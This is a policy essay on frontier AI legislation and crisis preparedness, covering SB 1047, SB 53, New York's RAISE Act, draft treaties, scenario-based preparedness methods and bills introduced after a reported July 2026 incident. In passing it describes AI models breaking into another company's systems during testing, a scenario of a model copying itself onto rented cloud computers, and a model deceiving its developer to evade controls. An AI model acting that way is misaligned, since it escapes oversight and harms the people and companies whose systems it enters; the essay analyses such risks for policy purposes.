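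He argued that emergency powers should be written in advance because officials with no clear authority might lose days working out what they were allowed to do, or might overreact and nationalise the whole industry over a marginal threat. Deciding beforehand makes a proportionate response more likely. This is a good argument for having emergency powers in law, but not for making them as broad as the 2024 bill did.

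The group also found that a finished bill goes out of date when politics change. After Republicans took control of Washington, it rewrote the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy. Center for AI Policy (2025) announced the new version on 29 April 2025. This version exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. The first bill's medium tier had started at 10^24 FLOP, a training run that cost under $1 million. Under the new bill, an independent auditor would certify a model's safeguards, and a smaller federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit. The bill also added compensation for innocent parties to the emergency powers, and it let groups sue only over disasters that caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

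The 2024 draft was released without congressional sponsors, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later, Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices, three of which had accepted the group's edits to their own bills. None of those bills passed, and he listed no sponsor for the group's bill. The closest bill in Congress was introduced in the Senate in December 2024 and based on a framework by Mitt Romney and three colleagues. It proposed a federal review office and a ban on deploying risky models, according to *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Green-Lowe thought it too narrow because it covered people misusing AI to make weapons but not AI that pursues goals of its own. The bill lapsed about two weeks after it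 was introduced, when that Congress ended.

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June 2025, 13 months before the incidents of July 2026, that the Center for AI Policy had shut down for lack of funding. A group whose strategy is to wait for a crisis needs donors who will fund it until one happens. Anyone could still have picked up the bill, but the people who had explained it in those 406 meetings no longer worked at the center.

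### How SB 1047 changed in seven months

California's SB 1047 was milder than the model bill and had a sponsor from the start. Opponents still sometimes treated the two as one project. Chilson's article, for example, presented the model bill's emergency powers and SB 1047 as products of the same movement. An ambitious model bill can therefore draw opposition to a more modest one.

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) contains the February text, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the version that legislators sent to the governor.

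| Provision | As introduced, February 2024 | As vetoed, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety determination | Before training, the developer decides whether it can rule out hazardous capabilities | None. The developer must take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks |
| State body | A Frontier Model Division reviews developers' certifications and writes standards | A Board of Frontier Models. Developers send yearly statements to the attorney general |
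| Shutdown capability | Covers all copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Covers training, and only the copies and derivatives the developer controls |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of development costs excluding labour, then up to 30% | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30%, mainly after harm or imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who report violations | Also protects contractors' staff, and warnings about dangerous models when nobody has broken a rule |
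| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the new division | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general |

The safety determination was the most unusual part of the original bill. A developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to make weapons that kill large numbers of people and causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to allow a safety margin and consider what outside experts could get the model to do by training it further. A developer that made the determination certified its reasons under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

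Very few frontier developers could honestly have made that determination before training. The bill offered a shortcut for a model that would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than one already considered safe, but a company building the most capable model yet could not use it. Such a company would have had to secure the model, prepare a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training.

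Chilson described this in Reason as having to prove a negative to a hostile regulator, which could then block the project. Proving a negative is a fair description of the determination, but a developer that could not make one could still train its model unless an unreasonable risk remained. The February text also gave the new division no power to approve or refuse training. It could write guidance, charge fees and advise the attorney general, who would have had to persuade a court. The threat of perjury was also less serious than it sounded, because perjury in California means swearing to something one knows is false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified.

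More seriously, the original shutdown clause covered every copy of a model on computers held by "a person" without saying which person. If that meant anybody, a developer that had published a model's weights could never comply. The final text limited the duty to copies the developer controls, and required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

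Some amendments strengthened the bill. The February version required release safeguards only before commercial, public or widespread use of a model, while the final version also required them before a developer used the model internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. The amendments added yearly independent audits and required developers to publish their safety protocols, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The final version still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would judge that risk first, and a court might review the judgement later.

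Late amendments can introduce mistakes. Legislators wanted companies that paid for extensive fine-tuning to take over responsibility from the original developer, so they set a threshold of $10 million. Read literally, the final definition in AGORA's copy counts a fine-tuned model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, though the drafters presumably meant less than that. The literal reading would leave out the cheap fine-tuning people use to strip the safeguards from an open model, which was one of the main concerns behind the bill.

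### The veto and the reply

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Elon Musk supported it, and Nancy Pelosi, whose district is in San Francisco, criticised it. Anthropic thought it good on balance. OpenAI was among its Silicon Valley opponents (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), a Meta executive had told legislators that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist".

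Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives three main reasons. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he announced the same day that experts would help the state develop a better approach (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

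Wiener and the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to the veto in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and said he would have welcomed the criticisms while there was still time to make changes. He added that voluntary commitments were unenforceable. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the tech industry's money and influence.

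Wiener was right that Newsom's first two objections are in tension. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more models, which Silicon Valley would have disliked even more. The point about high-risk settings makes sense for an AI system that screens job applicants, but less sense for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because that person can ask for help through an ordinary chatbot. Newsom's third objection was stronger, because nobody could reliably measure much in 2024, but a duty to take reasonable care depends less on a settled science of testing than the original safety determination did.

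### The California report and SB 53

The expert group's final report (Bommasani et al., June 2025) recommended disclosure, outside testing, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. The group drew partly on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies knew about dangers long before the public did.

Wiener had not waited for them. In January 2025 he introduced SB 53, which initially revived two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047, its whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for researchers. In July, after the report came out, he added safety frameworks and incident reports. Newsom signed the bill in September, and most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026:

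- **Safety framework.** A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It has to review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
- **Transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.
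- **Internal use.** Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.
- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
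- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The statutory text on Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

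SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies. The bill also defines incidents more narrowly. The vetoed bill counted the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 counts theft or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. One category requires no injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

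### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. According to *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025), its two central duties were for large developers to publish a safety protocol and to implement "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

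Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreed version follows California's SB 53 closely and drops the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But it is stricter than SB 53 in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

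| | SB 53 | RAISE, as agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with a yearly review | Published, with a yearly review |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
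| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, defended the June version. Critics had complained that it used vague words such as "appropriate", that the attorney general had too few resources, that there were too few auditors, and that the penalties were too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib answered that such objections apply to almost any law, since all regulators have limited resources and courts decide what is reasonable every day. He also doubted that opponents who asked for a better federal law would get one soon.

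This argument is persuasive for RAISE and the final SB 1047, but less so for the original safety determination, which posed a difficulty specific to AI. The determination required a developer to rule out a capability that no test can rule out, whereas a negligence rule requires it to act sensibly given what it could know.

### Unworkable or merely unwelcome

If opponents disliked a provision only because it was unworkable, they should have accepted a workable version. Their response to a revised version is therefore a rough way to tell the two explanations apart.

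The safety determination fails on its merits, and legislators were right to replace it with reasonable care. But reasonable care, an ordinary legal standard, also disappeared from SB 53 and then from RAISE. The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models disappeared too. Resistance from industry and two governors seems to explain those losses better than any defect in the wording. Newsom's choices also suggest this. He had criticised SB 1047 for regulating models by size and ignoring how people used them, but a year later he signed a law that kept the 10^26 threshold and still ignored use. A more generous reading is that a crude threshold is tolerable when the duties attached to it are light. Both explanations are probably partly true, and under either one, the strength of the duties mattered more to him than the threshold.

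Legislators fixed a defect in the shutdown requirement, but SB 53 still omitted the requirement. A bipartisan House bill revived it after the OpenAI breach, as Politico reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Wiener added an audit requirement to a draft of SB 53, to start in 2030, and then removed it. Cost and opposition surely played a part, but few people were qualified to audit a frontier developer, and without enough qualified auditors such a law will produce paperwork rather than real scrutiny. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises a federal bill from July 2026 that addresses the shortage by having the government license verification organisations. These organisations could refer an imminent catastrophic risk to officials for an emergency order.

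The duties that stayed in the bills with little opposition were closest to what leading companies already did. Several had voluntarily published safety frameworks before any state required one, so a law that made them keep publishing required little change. But the law also bound them to what they had published, and it applied to competitors that had published nothing.

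## Planning for the next AI crisis, 2025 to mid-2026

The federal government lost much of its interest in regulating frontier AI in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* notes that the summit series had begun in Britain as the "AI Safety Summit" and was now called the "AI Action Summit". That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause from a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws in December.

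Some people who wanted AI rules decided that little would pass until something went wrong, and openly began preparing for a crisis. In April 2026, The Progressive's opinion piece *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* called for "prepared legislation on the shelf" and a legal power to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis began. It complained that California required companies to report AI catastrophes but that no government body had the power to respond. Other groups supplied more detail but disagreed about what to prepare.

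### Treaties for use after a crisis

Chatham House based its March 2026 recommendations on a pessimistic view of diplomacy. It judged that the United States saw no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty and that China could not accept outside access to its developers' model weights. It called preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" to governments reaching an agreement before one.

Chatham House's main example of a treaty text prepared in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years. Chatham House concludes that drafters should settle an AI treaty's scope, main obligations and wording before a crisis. The draft should use existing enforcement bodies and be divided into modules, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis.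 Governments could help to write it without promising to adopt it. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who bears the costs and how much sovereignty each state gives up, until they were ready to bring the treaty into force.

Kigali is a favourable example because it amended the Montreal Protocol, which already had nearly every country as a member and a fund to help poorer ones comply, and because no sudden disaster forced the deal. AI has no comparable treaty to amend. Postponing the questions about cost and sovereignty would also leave the hardest bargaining for the crisis, when negotiators would have the least time.

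Chatham House wants each country to have contingency powers that take effect automatically when set conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and contact their foreign counterparts, subject to court oversight and strict transparency rules. AI safety institutes would get formal roles in crisis response, and developers would build in ways to shut their models down. But Chatham House does not specify the triggers, which are the difficult part to draft. If a law's trigger were "serious harm caused by AI", officials could spend weeks arguing over the cause. A narrower trigger would be quicker to apply but might not cover the crisis that occurred.

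*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's full draft treaty, with very low compute limits. Few people had attempted such a text, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also a draft treaty, had already made that complaint.

Besides limiting compute and restricting research, the agreement would set up an executive council run by the United States and China, which other powerful states could join later. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing AI chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers' reports. Inspectors at monitored facilities would check whether clusters were running existing models or training new ones. Countries that refused to join might face sanctions, and members would disrupt a superintelligence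 project if they had to.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. They wrote the text because leaders who change their minds will need a draft to negotiate from, and because monitoring will get harder as chips spread. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would need a couple of years to catch up. They acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice some useful AI and the American lead, among other things, and could give authoritarian governments new openings.

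The compute thresholds in a treaty like this go out of date while it waits to be adopted. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At a threefold annual fall, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2027 would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP in November 2025, more than twice what DeepSeek used for R1. The agreement lets its members change the thresholds, so the text could remain usable, but somebody would have to keep redoing the technical work. Once the agreement took effect, MIRI would slow the fall in required compute by allowing monitored developers to use only algorithms that predated it.

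China has also done some emergency planning for AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a Chinese standards committee has applied the country's four-phase emergency framework to AI. This gives foreign officials a counterpart to talk to about incidents, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centres.

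### Response plans and a checklist

A response plan sets out who does what in an emergency, and officials can often adopt one without new legislation. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues assessed how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three threats: a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on preparing for AI security incidents. In October, RAND argued for planning how to respond to a loss of control and outlined how to start.

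Mengesha and colleagues object that each of these papers examines one class of threat in depth and doesn't cover the rest. That is a little unfair to Wasil and colleagues, who covered three classes, though they still picked their scenarios by hand.

Another proposal, the "February 2020" checklist, was meant for organisations that would be lobbying during the crisis. Someone working in AI policy wrote it for an event in early 2026, and it takes its name from the month before COVID-19 began to dominate politics in most Western countries. Every AI organisation would pick the one to three crises it thought most likely to make AI the top issue in American life. For each, it would list specific tasks that staff could start immediately, and update the list twice a year. Staff would then consider what they would wish they had done before the crisis, such as getting to know the congressional aides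 who would be involved.

The proposal came from someone who had asked people expecting very powerful AI within two or three years what they would do when politicians finally paid attention. They usually said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. Even a poor checklist is better than that, and writing one takes a few days of staff time. A group that announces the crisis too early damages everyone else's credibility, but the proposer argued that people fear this embarrassment so much that they will probably act too late. That seems right for an organisation with a reputation to protect, and less so for one that needs attention to raise money.

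### Planning for many crises at once

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a method for identifying government capabilities that would help across many futures, without having to guess the crisis correctly. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, takes a similar approach and selects twenty policy options that perform well in all five of its scenarios.

Mengesha and colleagues object to the usual method of ranking risks by likelihood and impact because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a new kind of AI disaster. The UK's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any expected to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Either limit could exclude an AI crisis until shortly before it happened.

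The researchers began with a grid of scenarios covering four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat they fixed three two-way distinctions in advance, giving eight combinations. For loss of control, the distinctions are whether a few actors or many have the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. They looked for a scenario to fit each combination and kept the most severe if several fitted. A full grid would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the number as 28 in its limitations section and includes 29 in one of its charts.

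They then listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for instance, together mean the ability to cut off the use of a model that is already in service. A rater judges each capability in each scenario:

| Rating | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation? | Yes or no |
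| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much damage would using it do? | 1 to 3 |

The first three are gates. If a capability is not applicable, the rater leaves the rest blank.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A rater assessing the power to contain it divides the episode into stages. The rater then scores effectiveness at the earliest stage where the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach the model. The choice of stage matters because an order to a cloud company might end the crisis on the first day but achieve very little once the model had copied itself to several countries.

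A government then picks a rule for turning ratings into priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability is scored by the share of scenarios in which it applies, is at least partly effective and does no severe damage. Under a stricter rule, only the highest effectiveness rating counts.

The researchers did the ratings themselves and had time to cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was the strict rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model rose to the top, at 32%. The researchers thought governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them at once, so a government that had only 11 might still fail.

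Improvisation worked better for some threats than others. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This makes sense because most governments already have health agencies and cyber-defence teams, but no agency has experience containing a model that resists.

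Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative because the ratings reflect the raters' prior beliefs, another team would have drawn a different grid, and giving every scenario equal weight is a choice. Their scenarios fit a future of very fast AI progress better than a slow one. The method assumes a generally competent government and does not measure what any real government can do. It also does not specify when to act, so it cannot supply the triggers missing from Chatham House's recommendations.

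They suggest that if the ranking stays stable under different rules, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The stability is less meaningful than it sounds, because most of the rules they compare use the same effectiveness rating and differ only in what they add to it, so a capability that scores well on effectiveness will rank well under nearly all of them. A full set of ratings from independent experts would be a better test, but it would take a lot of work because 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 combinations, each with up to five ratings.

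Even so, two of the paper's recommendations need neither a full set of ratings nor much money. Governments could already name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check which contacts they have with AI companies and allied regulators. The paper also identifies a weakness in California's and New York's reporting laws, which rely on whoever receives an incident report being able to work out what happened and contain it, but do nothing to create that ability.

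### Whether a crisis will help

gabsherm makes the best argument for preparing texts and contacts now. A campaign against a stable risk can lose a vote, regroup and try again years later. AI might go from fairly limited to dangerous within a few years, so advocates may get only a handful of chances, and a bad law passed in the first would make the later ones harder.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls* (March 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, gives three reasons to doubt that crises will provide those chances.

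The next AI crisis may never come in a form that helps policy proposals get adopted. Safeguards may stop amateurs from causing small disasters, so that the first serious attack comes from a determined group and does enormous damage. Near-misses rarely make national news. Job losses may build up too slowly for any single month to cause alarm.

A shock may also come without anyone connecting it to AI. After a cyberattack on the power grid, officials restore power first and ask much later how the hackers became so skilled. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a scenario in which an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

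The public may first notice AI for the wrong reason. Politicians will turn to people who work on deepfakes if the first big scandal concerns a deepfake, and to unions and employers if it concerns unemployment. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because parties and lawmakers will then take positions that they later defend. He compares this to the Maginot Line, which France built in response to a real threat and the German army went around in 1940.

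*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post from mid-2026, draws on similar doubts to set out a test for warning shots, which it defines as events that alert people to a much larger danger and lead them to act on it. To work, a warning shot has to be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and surprising. People also have to blame AI for it and want to restrain AI afterwards, and somebody has to have a policy ready.

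An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid enough, but it would probably be hard to blame on AI, since scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. It might also increase support for using AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a water or power company is easier to trace to AI, but the natural response is to buy AI for defence. The post concludes that a successful warning shot may well never come. However, it sets a very high standard for success, counting only responses that would help to prevent superintelligence. A crisis that led to an incident-reporting law would not meet that standard but could still be worth preparing for.

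A House bill on shutting models down followed the OpenAI breach of July 2026, which counts against the claim that near-misses have no political effect. Leicht's point about attribution holds up better. The breach was easy to connect to AI because OpenAI disclosed it, which a criminal group would not do. Leicht recommends two preparations that don't involve drafting a bill: investing in ways to identify AI's role in an attack quickly, and building alliances with the unions and AI ethics groups that would become prominent in a different crisis. Quick attribution would help most with ambiguous incidents, and *Preparing for a warning shot* says almost nobody was working out how to respond to those.

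Elections are more predictable than disasters. In January 2026, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* expected a brief policy window right after that year's midterms. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he predicted that neither party would want to face voters again without having acted on AI. A Congress under that pressure may well want a bill about jobs.

### Pushing now

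Some advocates think it is a mistake to wait for a crisis. The August 2026 post *Warning shots* calls it grim that many people hope for a disaster, and argues that they do not need one. In other industries, it says, politicians could usually wait for an accident because their own lives were not at risk. An AI that could kill everyone threatens them too, so the post argues that those who understand the danger should treat it like a possible war.

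The post's best historical comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. But they responded by trying to build the bomb first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on terms. Politicians who come to believe that superintelligence is possible might just as easily race to build it.

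A more practical argument for campaigning now is that a crisis only helps people who have already explained the risk. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that the public will not understand an accident as a warning unless somebody has first spent years on petitions, op-eds and conversations. This fits Birkland's finding that a crisis does more to change policy where organised groups are ready to use it. Drafting proposals for a crisis and campaigning before one therefore need not compete much, except for money and staff.

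Campaigning also has drawbacks, as Leicht's earlier essay *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* (Tech Policy Press, December 2024) explains. Safety advocates in Europe mainly wanted the AI Act to include rules for general-purpose models. To save the whole act from failing at the last minute, they ended up on the same side as a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and parties on the right. They won their rules but then found it harder to present AI safety as a separate, less partisan cause.

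### Building capacity before making rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that governments should prepare, but they would focus mostly on people and information rather than restrictions. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that it will eventually need some government oversight. Because competent agencies take years to build, they argue that governments should start now and leave strict rules until they know more. Bullock was also lead author on the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 analysis of federal powers.

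Winter and Bullock propose that Congress require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, and give CAISI a legal mandate and more money. Independent audits would follow once the reporting rules worked. Governments would write security standards for model weights, loosen their hiring rules and perhaps keep a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies. These measures should put very little burden on companies, so Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on them. In their view, even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost if the alternative is to mismanage a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

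They sometimes understate the burden. They describe the rule Biden's officials proposed as about five companies each sending an email every few months, and leave out the detailed questions the companies would then have had to answer.

Much of their essay argues that governments should not write detailed rules early. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. Its hands-off approach to the early internet worked better. Strict regulation of nuclear power probably kept coal plants open and so caused deaths from air pollution. Rules are also hard to remove once they exist. The same arguments are the strongest case for waiting for evidence before regulating at all, the position of writers such as Adam Thierer, who defends "permissionless innovation".

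Winter and Bullock reject that position. Someone has to collect the evidence, and officials who start only when the danger is obvious will lack the staff to interpret it. Institutions are also bad at noticing exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

Their AI example is less convincing. They argue that SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have become obsolete within months, because DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. But even MIRI does not consider models like R1 dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek showed that strong performance was getting cheaper, but it did not show that the threshold had let through a model the bill was meant to stop. Their proposal to let an agency update the definition is still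 sensible.

Winter and Bullock worry most about bad rules that stay in force for decades. MIRI, by contrast, compares AI developers to a driver in fog who should brake because there is a cliff ahead at an unknown distance. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped. The second point is a good objection to an American pause but a weaker one to MIRI's agreement, which includes China. Their argument against that agreement is that it has no realistic chance of adoption soon. Scher and colleagues would agree, which is why they prepared it for later use.

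Winter and Bullock also deliberately leave out new emergency powers, which Chatham House and The Progressive both want. They point to the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, a government might need those same powers to cut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model.

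This is a serious objection to broad powers like those in the Center for AI Policy's first bill, but a weaker one to narrow powers. Winter and Bullock themselves recommend rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs, which are similar to Chatham House's triggers. If Congress set both the condition and the permitted response in advance, an official would have less opportunity to abuse these powers than under a general emergency law.

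### Too many researchers, too few advocates

All of these plans need someone to turn them into legal text and take it to lawmakers. People involved in the Center for AI Policy's model bill complained in 2025 that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, so many good ideas were "orphaned". Researchers had suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with humanity, and had even worked out the profit brackets, but apparently nobody had written the clause for a company's charter. It seems nobody had also drafted a letter assuring companies that the government would not prosecute them under antitrust law for discussing safety standards. Researchers had proposed a crisis hotline between the United States and China, but had not planned in detail who would answer it.

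Drafting also exposes problems that research papers can avoid. Congressional offices kept asking the Center for AI Policy which department would run its proposed agency. The center's staff learned from NIST that it did not want to enforce anything, a preference rarely mentioned in the academic literature. They settled on a new office in the Commerce Department.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post whose author declares an interest in the matter, argues that the beliefs of some 100 to 1,000 influential people will determine how much political will exists, and that most of them do not yet take superintelligence seriously. On this view, drafting more proposals would help only after more of these people had been persuaded.

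Both complaints are plausible, but the three-to-one ratio does not show that the field has too many researchers. Some proposals do need an advocate, such as the antitrust letter, which a competent lawyer could probably draft in a week. A law requiring models to pass a safety test still needs a reliable test, and hiring more lobbyists would not produce one.

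## The incidents of July 2026 and the bills already written

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases.

Some advocates had prepared for a crisis, and several bills were finished or nearly finished when it came. Congress had passed none of them by early December. The sponsors of one bill promoted it as a response to the breach, but it probably would not have covered the breach.

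### What was ready in July

The oldest text was S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, about ten months before the breach. It would make developers take part in federal evaluations. The Energy Department would have to start testing within 90 days of enactment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests, some of them classified, would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" such as loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to critical infrastructure.

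In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft included a three-year preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

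Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the preemption and sharpened the rules on audits and incident reports, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. In the same release, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, later endorsed the bill. The public criticism seems to have improved the text considerably, and nearly all the revision happened before anyone outside the companies knew about the breach.

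OpenAI and Anthropic had also published policy frameworks in June. OpenAI's framework called for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents, according to the company's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

The AI Kill Switch Act came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models on the 21st, and Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on the 23rd, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. These dates come from Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, though its headline wrongly places the bill's introduction before the breach.

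The draft is dated 13 July, three days before the first disclosure, so Lieu's office could not have written the bill in response to the news. The date does not show that the office had been preparing the bill for long.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others access, for example through a website, to an AI system that they operate and that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or to a product they operate that is built on such a system. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

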